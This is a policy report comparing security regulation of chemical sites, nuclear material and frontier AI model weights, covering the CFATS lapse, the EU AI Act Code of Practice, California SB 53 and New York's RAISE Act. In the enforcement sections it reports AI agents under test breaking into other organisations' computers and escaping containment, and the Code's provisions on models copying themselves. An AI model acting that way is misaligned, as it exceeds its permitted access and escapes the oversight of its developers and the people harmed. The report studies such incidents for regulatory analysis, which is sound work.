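Every plan was judged against the same 18 performance standards. The table groups them by security objective, following a CISA (2020) training seminar, though some standards served more than one objective.

| Objective | Standards |
|---|---|
| Detection and delay | Perimeter; critical assets; screening and access; deterring, detecting and delaying attack; shipping and storage; theft and diversion; sabotage |
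| Cybersecurity | Cyber sabotage |
| Response | Emergency plans; training and drills; periods of elevated threat; threats specific to the site |
| Security management | Monitoring of equipment; personnel checks; reporting incidents; investigating incidents; responsible officials; records |

The standard on detection and delay followed the same reasoning as nuclear physical protection. The theft standard was a single line requiring sites to deter "theft or diversion of potentially dangerous chemicals". Diversion covers chemicals that leave the site through normal channels but reach the wrong people, for instance because a buyer lied about who they were. Locks and cameras do not stop such a buyer, so the dealer's plan also had to cover who could place an order, who could collect it and whether the stock matched the records, a check similar to the NRC's inventory difference for nuclear material.

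Sites in higher-risk tiers had to do more to meet the same standard. CISA told Tier 1 sites with theft chemicals to maintain a "high likelihood" of detecting an attack early, while a Tier 3 dealer could satisfy the same line of the regulations with less. DHS's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) suggested measures for each standard and tier, which the department described as examples with no legal force. Patrick Coyle, a chemical-industry veteran, noticed on his blog Chemical Facility Security News (*RBPS Guidance*, 2009) that the guidance had no measure on tamper-resistant valves for tank trucks in Tiers 3 and 4. He inferred that DHS never put a site that shipped theft chemicals in bulk into those tiers. DHS did not explain publicly exactly how it assigned tiers, so companies had to guess from such clues.

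The personnel standard required four checks on employees, and on visitors who could enter restricted areas without an escort. Employers could verify identity, criminal record and right to work themselves, but they could not check for terrorist ties because only the government has the terrorist watchlist. CISA therefore ran a vetting service, which it opened to the riskiest sites in December 2015 and extended to all covered sites in July 2019. A company could submit names directly, rely on another DHS vetting scheme, electronically verify a transport worker's credential, or look at a badge from a federal programme that vets its holders. CISA considered looking at a badge the weakest option because badges can be fake or revoked.

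The service vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. It cost CISA around $500,000 a year, or about $300,000 per match over the life of the service, excluding what companies spent submitting names. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone meant to steal chemicals, but vetting may have deterred others from applying, and it gave employers a check they could not buy.

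The cyber standard required sites to deter "cyber sabotage", chiefly by keeping intruders out of the computers that run industrial processes, along with critical business systems. The fear at a chlorine plant was that an attacker would open a valve remotely, while at the fertiliser dealer it was more likely a false order in the sales system. Neither threat involved copying valuable files, so the wording of this standard would need more change than any other part of CFATS before it could apply to model weights.

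The guidance also aged worst. In 2020 GAO found that the department had not revised it, including its advice on cyber security, for more than ten years, and the copy that CISA later distributed was still dated May 2009. The standard stayed current because it named a required result, not a technology. But companies look to the guidance to learn how much protection is enough, and this advice was written before ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for payment, had become a common industrial problem. CISA had been preparing stronger physical and cyber standards when its authority expired.

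### The backlog and the inspections

By mid-2012, five years into the programme, DHS had not approved any site security plans, according to *Plant Security Gains Ground* in C&EN, the American Chemical Society's news magazine. In April 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the plans then waiting. The regulations gave companies deadlines of 60, 90 and 120 days but set no deadline for the department to approve a plan.

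New managers overhauled the procedure and approved more than 800 plans in the next 18 months. DHS regulated over 4,000 sites at the time, and at that pace approving the rest would have taken about six more years, though officials expected it to take at least three. C&EN reported that the delays and management problems had also made legislators reluctant to pass a separate law for the programme, which until then had depended on clauses in annual spending bills.

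Congress renewed CFATS in December 2014. C&EN's *Congress Extends Security Program For Chemical Facilities* reported that the law extended the program for four years, protected employees who reported unsafe conditions and gave union representatives a part in security decisions. DHS explained that the law also let lower-risk sites, those in Tiers 3 and 4, get their plans approved quickly if they adopted specific measures that the department had listed as sufficient. In effect, Congress offered these sites a prescriptive rule as an alternative to the flexible one, to save reviewers the work of judging each design on its merits.

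By the time the program lapsed in 2023, inspections were running at a regular pace. Visiting 3,200 sites every two years takes about 133 inspections a month. Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, reported an average of 160 in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). She was arguing for renewal, but her figure is consistent with that schedule. She also reported that more than a third of inspections found security gaps.

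That share is the best evidence from CFATS on the value of inspection. Many of these companies fell short even though they had promised specific measures in writing and knew that an inspector would come. CISA officials gave GAO examples that included alarm systems nobody was monitoring, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. Coyle told Chemistry World that companies generally fixed such problems once they knew of them, but had missed them because the work had nothing to do with delivering products. The figure does not show how many of the gaps a thief could have used, or whether sites without a plan did worse, since nobody inspected those sites.

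In 2020 the department also found that the programme had cost much less than DHS had forecast in 2007. This weakens the complaint that flexible standards would be ruinously expensive, but it does not show how many thefts the spending prevented.

There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator of model weights would not face a queue of 4,000 plans. Its reviews could still start slowly. DHS had trouble finding a workable way to judge plans for many different kinds of site, and no reviewer would have experience with plans for protecting weights.

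### Secret plans and the hacked filing system

Like the NRC, DHS restricted access to security plans. It put them, along with vulnerability assessments, inspection documents and related records, in a protected category called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Only people with a "need to know" could see these records, such as company staff, inspectors and state or local officials with a security task. They had to mark every page, lock paper copies in a safe or similar container and destroy them when finished. The public could not get the records through freedom-of-information requests, and anyone who leaked them risked a civil penalty.

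Because site security plans were secret, people living near a plant could not read them, and outside researchers could not compare them or check whether DHS had judged them well. The quality of oversight depended heavily on GAO and Congress, which could see the plans.

The rules on computers were looser than those for nuclear Safeguards Information. A company had to take "reasonable steps" to protect electronic copies. Companies submitted their Top-Screens, assessments and plans to DHS through a website, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

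Hackers broke into that system on 23 January 2024, six months after the programme lapsed. They got in through an Ivanti remote-access product, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. Security Affairs quotes CISA's finding that an intruder installed a web shell, a hidden page for sending commands to a machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January.

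CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reported no evidence that anyone had copied data out, and investigators saw no intrusion beyond the Ivanti device. The agency still warned that the intruder might have accessed Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, the names submitted for vetting and user accounts. Its letter to companies, CISA (2024), is dated 20 June, almost five months after the break-in.

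Every covered site had to file its plan in the same place, so a single compromised device put the plans of thousands of sites at risk. A company could not protect the copy CISA held, even if it had locked its own in a safe. The lapse made this worse in one respect, because CISA had lost its power to inspect the sites but still held their old plans. A regulator that collected weight-security plans would hold far fewer documents, but each would be of more interest to a foreign intelligence service. It could reduce the danger by reading plans at the developer's offices, or by storing them offline as NRC licensees do.

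### Why the authority ended

The 2014 law had an expiry date. Congress extended the programme for 15 months and then renewed it for three years, to July 2023. President Trump signed the renewal a day before the deadline, according to HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*.

On 25 July the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the authority for another two years. The Senate was about to leave for its summer recess, and the bill could pass in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, though Axios reported that he would have let the bill through in return for an amendment against duplicate federal programmes. The authority ran out that week, and Axios expected Congress to restore it in September.

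Paul argued that every company already has a "self-incentive" to protect hazardous chemicals, and that national rules favour big firms, which can afford compliance staff. He told Bloomberg Government (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*) that "nobody will notice" the lapse, since companies had had 20 years to harden their sites and would not pull down their fences.

The first argument leaves out the harm to outsiders that Orszag described. The industry did not support the second argument. Trade groups for chemical distributors and for small and midsize manufacturers wanted the programme renewed, as did the American Chemistry Council, which represents large producers.

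Paul was probably right about fences, but inspectors had mostly been finding other gaps, such as a missing background check or an alarm that nobody watched. Vetting and monitoring need constant attention and can decay without anyone deciding to remove them.

### What stopped, and what GAO found

According to the official notice in CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can no longer require companies to report chemicals, submit documents, admit inspectors or carry out the plans it has already approved. It cancelled its scheduled inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary service that offers advice and site visits to any company that asks.

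The government soon lost track of the chemicals. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous quantities in the first four months of the lapse. At that rate the number would have reached about 2,000 by late 2026, though other sites will have given up theirs. She also calculated that companies had made access decisions about roughly 36,000 people who had not been checked against a watchlist. DHS has since given a ratio of 13 matches in 500,000, which would mean about one match among the 36,000.

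GAO's report of September 2026 is the fullest account of what followed the 2023 lapse. GAO interviewed CISA officials, three trade associations, an industry council and six companies. The interviewees called the loss of watchlist vetting the biggest problem. GAO hand-picked the companies and does not treat their views as representative of the industry, but CISA reached the same conclusion about vetting.

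ChemLock, the voluntary substitute, then shrank too. The number of CISA staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 at the end of September 2024 to 52 a year later, after the government cut its workforce. CISA stopped most of ChemLock's site assessments and its inspectors' visits to individual facilities. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call, and that they had been able to discuss weaknesses candidly with their old contacts without fear of penalties.

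GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet staff voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS refused, citing privacy, legal questions and cost, and considered its existing advice sufficient. Companies cannot see the watchlist, so nobody checks chemical workers against it for their employers unless the workers hold a credential from another federal program.

Attempts to revive CFATS have failed. A matching Senate bill was introduced in 2023 but did not advance. The distributors' association told 3E, a chemical-compliance company, that Representative Laurel Lee, who had sponsored the House bill, later tried to add the programme to the annual defence bill. Paul has since become chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the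 programme had not resumed, and GAO's September 2026 report describes it as discontinued.

### A regime that depends on renewal

Expiry dates force legislators to review a programme, and Congress had reason to watch CFATS closely in the years when DHS approved no plans at all. But when Congress missed the deadline in 2023, every duty under CFATS ended at once, including duties that 409 members of the House had just voted to keep. The NRC's authority over nuclear sites does not expire, and a president who wants weaker nuclear security rules has to have the agency propose them, publish its reasons and take comments.

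Short authorisations also discourage the security spending that the programme is meant to produce. Suzanne Spaulding, the DHS official who oversaw the programme in 2014, told C&EN that companies deserved to know it would continue before they made large investments, and that some might ignore their duties if they expected Congress to end it. A new alarm system or a rebuilt store pays off over many years, but the extensions ran for as little as 15 months.

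The lapse has not shown whether the programme worked. Mark Green, who chaired the House homeland security committee in 2023, had asked GAO to study what would happen without it, and said when it expired, "I guess we'll find out this way". Three years later CISA had not assessed the effects. GAO tried to analyse the old inspection and enforcement records but gave up because the agency no longer kept them in a reliable form. Paul's prediction remains untested, and even three years without an attack would prove little, because terrorists seldom attacked American chemical sites while the programme was running. A future programme with an end date could avoid this problem by requiring the regulator to preserve its records and measure security before and after the programme expires.

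If Congress renewed the statute, CISA would still have to rebuild the programme to its 2023 state. It would need to locate the sites again, hire and train inspectors, and review plans that companies may have stopped following. The longer the lapse lasts, the closer CISA would come to starting over, which could create another backlog.

Other security laws can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about hacking threats, lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress voted in September to extend it only into early December, and that Paul, who wants free-speech provisions added, was again the obstacle to a longer extension. Industry groups warned that a new Treasury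 clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, which they linked to the advance of AI, depends on the law's protections.

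## What the law now requires of AI developers about model weights

AI laws contain far less about theft than the nuclear and chemical rules do. The European Union's AI Act covers the duty to protect model weights in one clause, and California's law covers it in one item of a list of ten. Developers need no licence to hold weights, so no regulator has to approve their security before they train a model. In Europe the detailed requirements come from a voluntary code, and in California they come from documents that developers write for themselves.

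### The European duty and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most capable general models on the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Paragraph 1(d), as reproduced in *Article 55* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

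The clause does not define "adequate", but Article 55 lets providers show compliance by following a code of practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published one in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the relevant part and a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A regulator can examine 15 companies closely, but hundreds of models could create the kind of backlog that delayed CFATS.

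Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. Article 55 also binds companies that have not signed, but they have to show the Commission in some other way that their security is adequate.

### What a signatory must do

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, which deals with weights, a signatory first sets a Security Goal stating which attackers its security is meant to stop. It then puts in place the measures in Appendix 4. Those listed below matter most for preventing theft.

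| Aim | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Know where every copy is | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that store weights |
| Prevent copying to other devices | Access controls on storage devices, with an alert when someone copies weights to a device outside the company's management |
| Protect stored and moving copies | Strong encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
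| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into memory that empties when the power goes off, and hardware that shields the running model from the rest of the machine |
| Limit access | Authorisation for only the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months |
| Slow down a theft | Limits on how fast data can leave any interface that reaches the weights |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, training in spotting insider threats, and sealed environments for models that might copy themselves |
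| Find weaknesses | Mock attacks, tests of staff integrity and outside security reviews |

Several of these measures resemble ones used in nuclear security. The register is like material accounting, although it can only list the copies that the company knows about. The limit on data flow delays a thief, as a thick vault door does. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief who can move a gigabyte a second will have them all in about 17 minutes, but at a megabyte a second the theft would take more than 11 days. Someone still has to notice the theft in that time, so the appendix also calls for monitoring on all networks and devices and a security team to respond to alerts.

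The appendix combines prescriptive and performance-based rules. Each measure has an objective, and a developer whose systems do not suit the measure can use a different one that achieves the same objective, as long as the developer justifies the substitution in writing. These rules are stricter than the CFATS guidance, whose suggested measures had no legal force, but looser than the nuclear rules because no official has to approve a substitution beforehand.

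Some of the Code's wording gives developers a lot of room. They can phase measures in as their models become more capable, and they need shielded hardware only "as appropriate". Regular independent reviews apply only where "internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer is the first to judge whether its own experts are good enough. A company with a large security team could therefore sign the Code and never bring in an outside reviewer. Under CFATS, more than a third of inspections found gaps at sites with approved plans, which suggests that this is a weak point.

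### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights. The exemption follows the same reasoning as RAND's point about published models, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that anyone can download.

If a company sells an older model alongside its flagship, and a rival publishes a model that beats the older one but not the flagship, the Code lets the company stop protecting the older model's weights from that day. It must still protect the flagship's. The nuclear categories never change in this way, because giving away some plutonium doesn't make the rest harmless.

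The Code has no method for deciding whether one model version is "inferior" to another when each is better at something. The older model might be worse than the published one at programming and mathematics but give better advice on virology. If the developer averaged the scores, it would drop protection for a model that could help a thief with biological weapons in ways no published model can. On a careful reading, the exemption would not apply here, because the older model's capabilities are not all inferior. But the developer makes the initial decision, and the Code does not require it to consult anyone.

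Article 55 contains no such exemption. A company that relied on the Code's wording and then lost an older model's weights would have a good defence, but the Commission could still argue that the Act required some protection.

### What the AI Office receives

Each signatory gives two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages serious risks in general. The company must give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it internally. The Model Report covers a particular model and is due by the time the model goes on the market.

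The Model Report is the closest thing in AI law to a site security plan. It must set out the Security Goal, every security measure in place, how those measures meet the goal, and the reasons for any substitution. It must also explain how far the measures match outside guidance, such as the RAND study of weight security that the Code gives as an example. If an outside firm has reviewed the company's security, the report should include the findings where confidentiality permits. The developer normally sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models.

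However, the AI Office does not approve the report, so a developer can submit it and launch the model on the same day. The developer can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. Companies publish summaries of both documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets.

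The Code is stricter about thefts that have already happened. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of its model's involvement, even if nobody has been injured. Exfiltration here includes a model copying itself and unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if the intruder transfers nothing. The signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

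### Models that are still in testing

It is unclear how far the Act protects a model before release, when its weights may be worth the most to a thief. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 55 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Code covers a model's whole life, and much of its appendix concerns "unreleased model parameters", another name for weights. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the Code only partly. The European Commission's *Recital 115* calls for protection along the entire lifecycle, but only "if appropriate".

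After AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, some lawyers argued that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

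That position deals better with escaped agents than with stolen weights. If an intelligence service copied an unreleased model and used it secretly in its own country, there might be no visible effect in Europe for years. The Commission would have trouble fining the developer for poor security, even if the developer had signed the Code. It would have a stronger case if the developer stored the unreleased weights on the same systems as the weights of a model already on sale, because the poor security would then have endangered a model the Act plainly covers.

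### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

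The Commission used these powers for the first time that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models about their cybersecurity and physical protection, mainly to learn how they kept humans or AI from stealing the model. She did not name the companies, but said the Commission had sent no request to others because it had already been in close contact with them. Companies must answer such requests. If one does not, the Commission can issue a further demand and fine the company for ignoring that demand.

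The EU may have questioned fewer companies about security than the reported total suggests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, and a spokesman said that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Euractiv reported that those requests were about copyright, and that the security questions went separately to an unspecified number of leading developers.

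The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the escaped agents, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A second round in November covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. None of this concerned a theft of weights, but a developer that cannot contain an agent in a test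 environment may also have trouble protecting its weights from thieves.

The Commission will find it harder to check companies' answers than to request them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people were working on AI safety before the new powers took effect, while the Code's drafting leaders had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Three civil society groups argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs the means to verify. The Commission is building secure facilities in which to test models itself, but these tests would show what a model can do, not whether a thief could get to its weights.

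### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity to prevent insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

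The wording covers sabotage as well as theft, but it sets no minimum level of protection. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

The statute does not define "unreleased," which has two possible meanings. It could describe weights that the developer has not published, including those of every closed model that customers use online. It could also describe the weights of a model that the developer has not yet launched, in which case the duty would end at launch, although the weights would be just as useful to a thief afterward.

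The first meaning, that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, fits the text of SB 53 better. "Unreleased" describes the weights, not the model, and a company that sells access to a model keeps its weights private. The statute also defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, but the legislators did not use that term here. The EU Code avoids the ambiguity by stating that protection continues until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A similar sentence in SB 53 would have made the meaning clear.

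A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $600 million. Under CFATS, a chemical company that defied an order could have owed more than $1 million after 25 days.

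The penalty may also encourage vague frameworks. A developer that promises to keep all weights on encrypted machines in two named buildings breaks the law if it moves a copy to a third, but it is much harder to catch a developer breaking a promise to "follow industry practice." Under CFATS, DHS could send back a plan that was too vague to meet a standard. California has no equivalent step, so the pressure to be specific has to come from customers, journalists and rivals who read the framework.

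### When a theft counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers the exfiltration of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a foreign group copies a frontier model's weights in March and the developer finds out in April. The developer has nothing to report under this part of the definition because nobody has been hurt. In November the group uses the model in an attack on a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers this, if it ever does. Another rule requires disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it too applies only to critical safety incidents as the law defines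 them. In Europe, the developer would have had to report the theft in April.

Under this definition, developers don't have to report a theft until it causes harm, although a warning would be most useful before then. Legislators chose this deliberately. The committee's analysis lists the narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm" among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The same changes dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's opponents included business groups such as the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported it.

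SB 53's whistleblower protections define incidents more broadly, also counting a theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. The broader definition affects which employees are protected, because the law covers those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the duty to report. An engineer who guards weights could therefore tell the Attorney General that the company was breaking its own framework, and could sue if the company retaliated. Without inspectors, the state's best source of information on whether a company follows its framework is employees like this.

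### New York, Illinois and further California bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same duty as in California to describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights", so the phrase is ambiguous in both laws.

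The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act listed the theft, unauthorised access or escape of model weights among its safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. The final law omits outside audits and has lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

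New York is stricter than California in two other respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules as well as enforce them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and may seek a similar leading role on AI. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department and help pay for its work, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and its owners but does not cover how it protects its weights. However, the department could later define "unreleased" or set out what a framework must contain, which no California agency can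 do under SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, whereas California dropped audits from its own bill. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, relied on private checkers instead of state inspectors. SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

Federal law may also override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one is adopted.

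### Federal measures

The federal government has addressed model weights mainly through export controls and procurement. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights and closed models less advanced than the best published one, much as the EU Code does. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

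Even in force, the rule would have protected weights from theft only indirectly, because export licences control transfers that the owner chooses to make. But the rule also attached security conditions to some of its exceptions, which would have given certain developers a federal standard for storing weights abroad.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it to suppliers through procurement rules. Developers that do no defence work have no obligations under the section.

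The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If the auditors examine how the companies store their weights, the Accord could lead to more checking than California's statute does, though companies could legally ignore the results.

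### Secret approved plans and published frameworks

Under the nuclear and chemical regimes, facilities kept their security plans from the public but submitted them in full to a regulator that could reject them. Under SB 53, anyone can read a developer's framework, but no official has to approve it, and the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require it to send that version to anyone.

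Publishing AI developers' frameworks lets anyone compare two of them and ask why one promises less, which outsiders could not do with chemical plants' plans. It also avoids creating a central store of sensitive plans like the one that hackers reached at CISA in 2024. But the details that make a security plan useful to an inspector would also help a thief, so a sensible developer will redact them. Readers can see the company's principles but cannot check whether its security measures work.

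The regimes also differ in how easily an operator can lower its standards. A nuclear operator needs the NRC's advance approval for a change that would make its plan less effective. A developer in California can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU Code, a developer sends the AI Office the new version, with a list of changes and the reasons for them, within five business days.

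The EU arrangement lies between the two. An official can read the full security description in confidence, while the public gets at most a summary. This would let the Commission question a weak plan after a model's launch, provided it has staff who can recognise one. The table compares the regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Plan | Approval | Stated attacker | Inspection | Maximum penalty |
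|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material (Part 73) | Secret security plan | NRC, before it grants a licence | Official design basis threat | NRC inspections and mock attacks | Fines, and loss of permission to operate |
| Chemical sites (CFATS, lapsed in 2023) | Secret site security plan | DHS, after a visit | None fixed; each site described its own threats | About every two years | $41,093 a day for defying an order, and closure |
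| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Confidential Framework and Model Report, with public summaries where necessary | None | Security Goal, which the developer sets above a minimum in the Code | None scheduled; the Commission can demand information and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
| California SB 53 | Public framework, with redactions | None | None | None | $1 million per violation |
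| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public framework, and a disclosure statement on ownership | None | None | No outside audit; the Department of Financial Services enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

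## The design basis threat in nuclear security

In engineering, a design basis is the set of conditions that a structure must be able to withstand. Dam builders, for example, choose a flood size, design the spillway to carry it, and accept that a larger flood might overtop the dam. A design basis threat applies the same idea to attackers. The NRC defines it as a general description of the attributes of people who might attempt sabotage, theft or diversion, against whom an operator must defend "with high assurance". The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a guide for governments and operators, includes the adversaries' intentions and capabilities in this description.

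A design basis threat describes the attackers a plant must prepare for. For example, a regulator might tell a fuel plant to prepare for six attackers with automatic rifles, one helper on the staff and a truck bomb of a stated weight. (The real figures are secret.) This description is an input to the effectiveness formula. Unlike a risk assessment, it doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is, whether it would succeed or how much harm would follow.

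The regulator would describe the six attackers' abilities but would not list methods such as ramming the gate or cutting through the roof. The plant would have to work out how the attackers could use those abilities. Congress told the NRC to consider long-lasting fires when it revised the design basis threat. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that set out the final rule, the NRC treated fire as a result of an attack and so left it out of the description of the attacker.

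The regulator has to choose a threat somewhere between the most likely attack and the worst one, so the six attackers are not a forecast. NRC and intelligence officials interviewed for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) knew of no specific plan to attack a reactor, and most vehicle bombs that terrorists had used were smaller than the one in the NRC's design basis threat. The NRC also does not claim to describe the worst case, because people can always imagine a worse attack.

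### What the public rule covers

The NRC's public description of the design basis threat is in Section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It defines two threats, radiological sabotage and the theft or diversion of a formula quantity of nuclear material. Power reactors must defend against sabotage, and fuel plants with Category I material must defend against both. The section describes the adversary's attributes in almost the same words for each threat.

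| Attribute | Public description |
|---|---|
| Manner of attack | Violent assault, stealth or deception, including diversions |
| Formation | One group, several groups, groups with lone individuals, or individuals alone, through one or more entry points |
| Training | Military skills, willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to find the right equipment or place |
| Inside help | Passive, such as giving information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining the violence |
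| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and accuracy at long range |
| Equipment | Whatever the attackers can carry, including explosives and incapacitating agents |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles to carry people and equipment |
| Vehicle bombs | A bomb on land or water, which may coincide with an assault |
| Insider | "An internal threat" |
| Computers | "A cyber attack" |

The theft and sabotage threats come with different secret guidance. NRC officials told GAO that the theft threat is more demanding because stolen bomb material could do far more harm than sabotage at a reactor. A thief has a harder job than a saboteur because the thief also has to get out.

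The NRC's 2007 rule requires an operator to be able to withstand every attack formation it lists. The draft had said "one or more teams", and the NRC changed it after commenters complained that the phrase would let an operator prepare for a single team and ignore the possibility of three. Preparing for only one formation could leave a plant vulnerable to another, because guards are better kept together against one large group and spread out against several small ones.

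Facilities that hold a formula quantity do not always have to defend against the theft threat. In 2005, Duke Energy received permission to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel at its Catawba reactor, and their plutonium technically met the threshold. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and plutonium made up less than 6 percent of the fuel. NRC staff concluded that thieves would not want the assemblies and waived several of the rules. Research reactors with highly enriched uranium do not have to defend against either threat. The NRC justified this mainly by the low risk of a radiation release, which is a weak answer to the commenters who asked about theft.

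The public text specifies that an armed attacker will have military training, but it does not describe any attributes of a cyber attacker, such as skill, budget or patience. Separate rules on digital systems cover the defences against cyber attacks.

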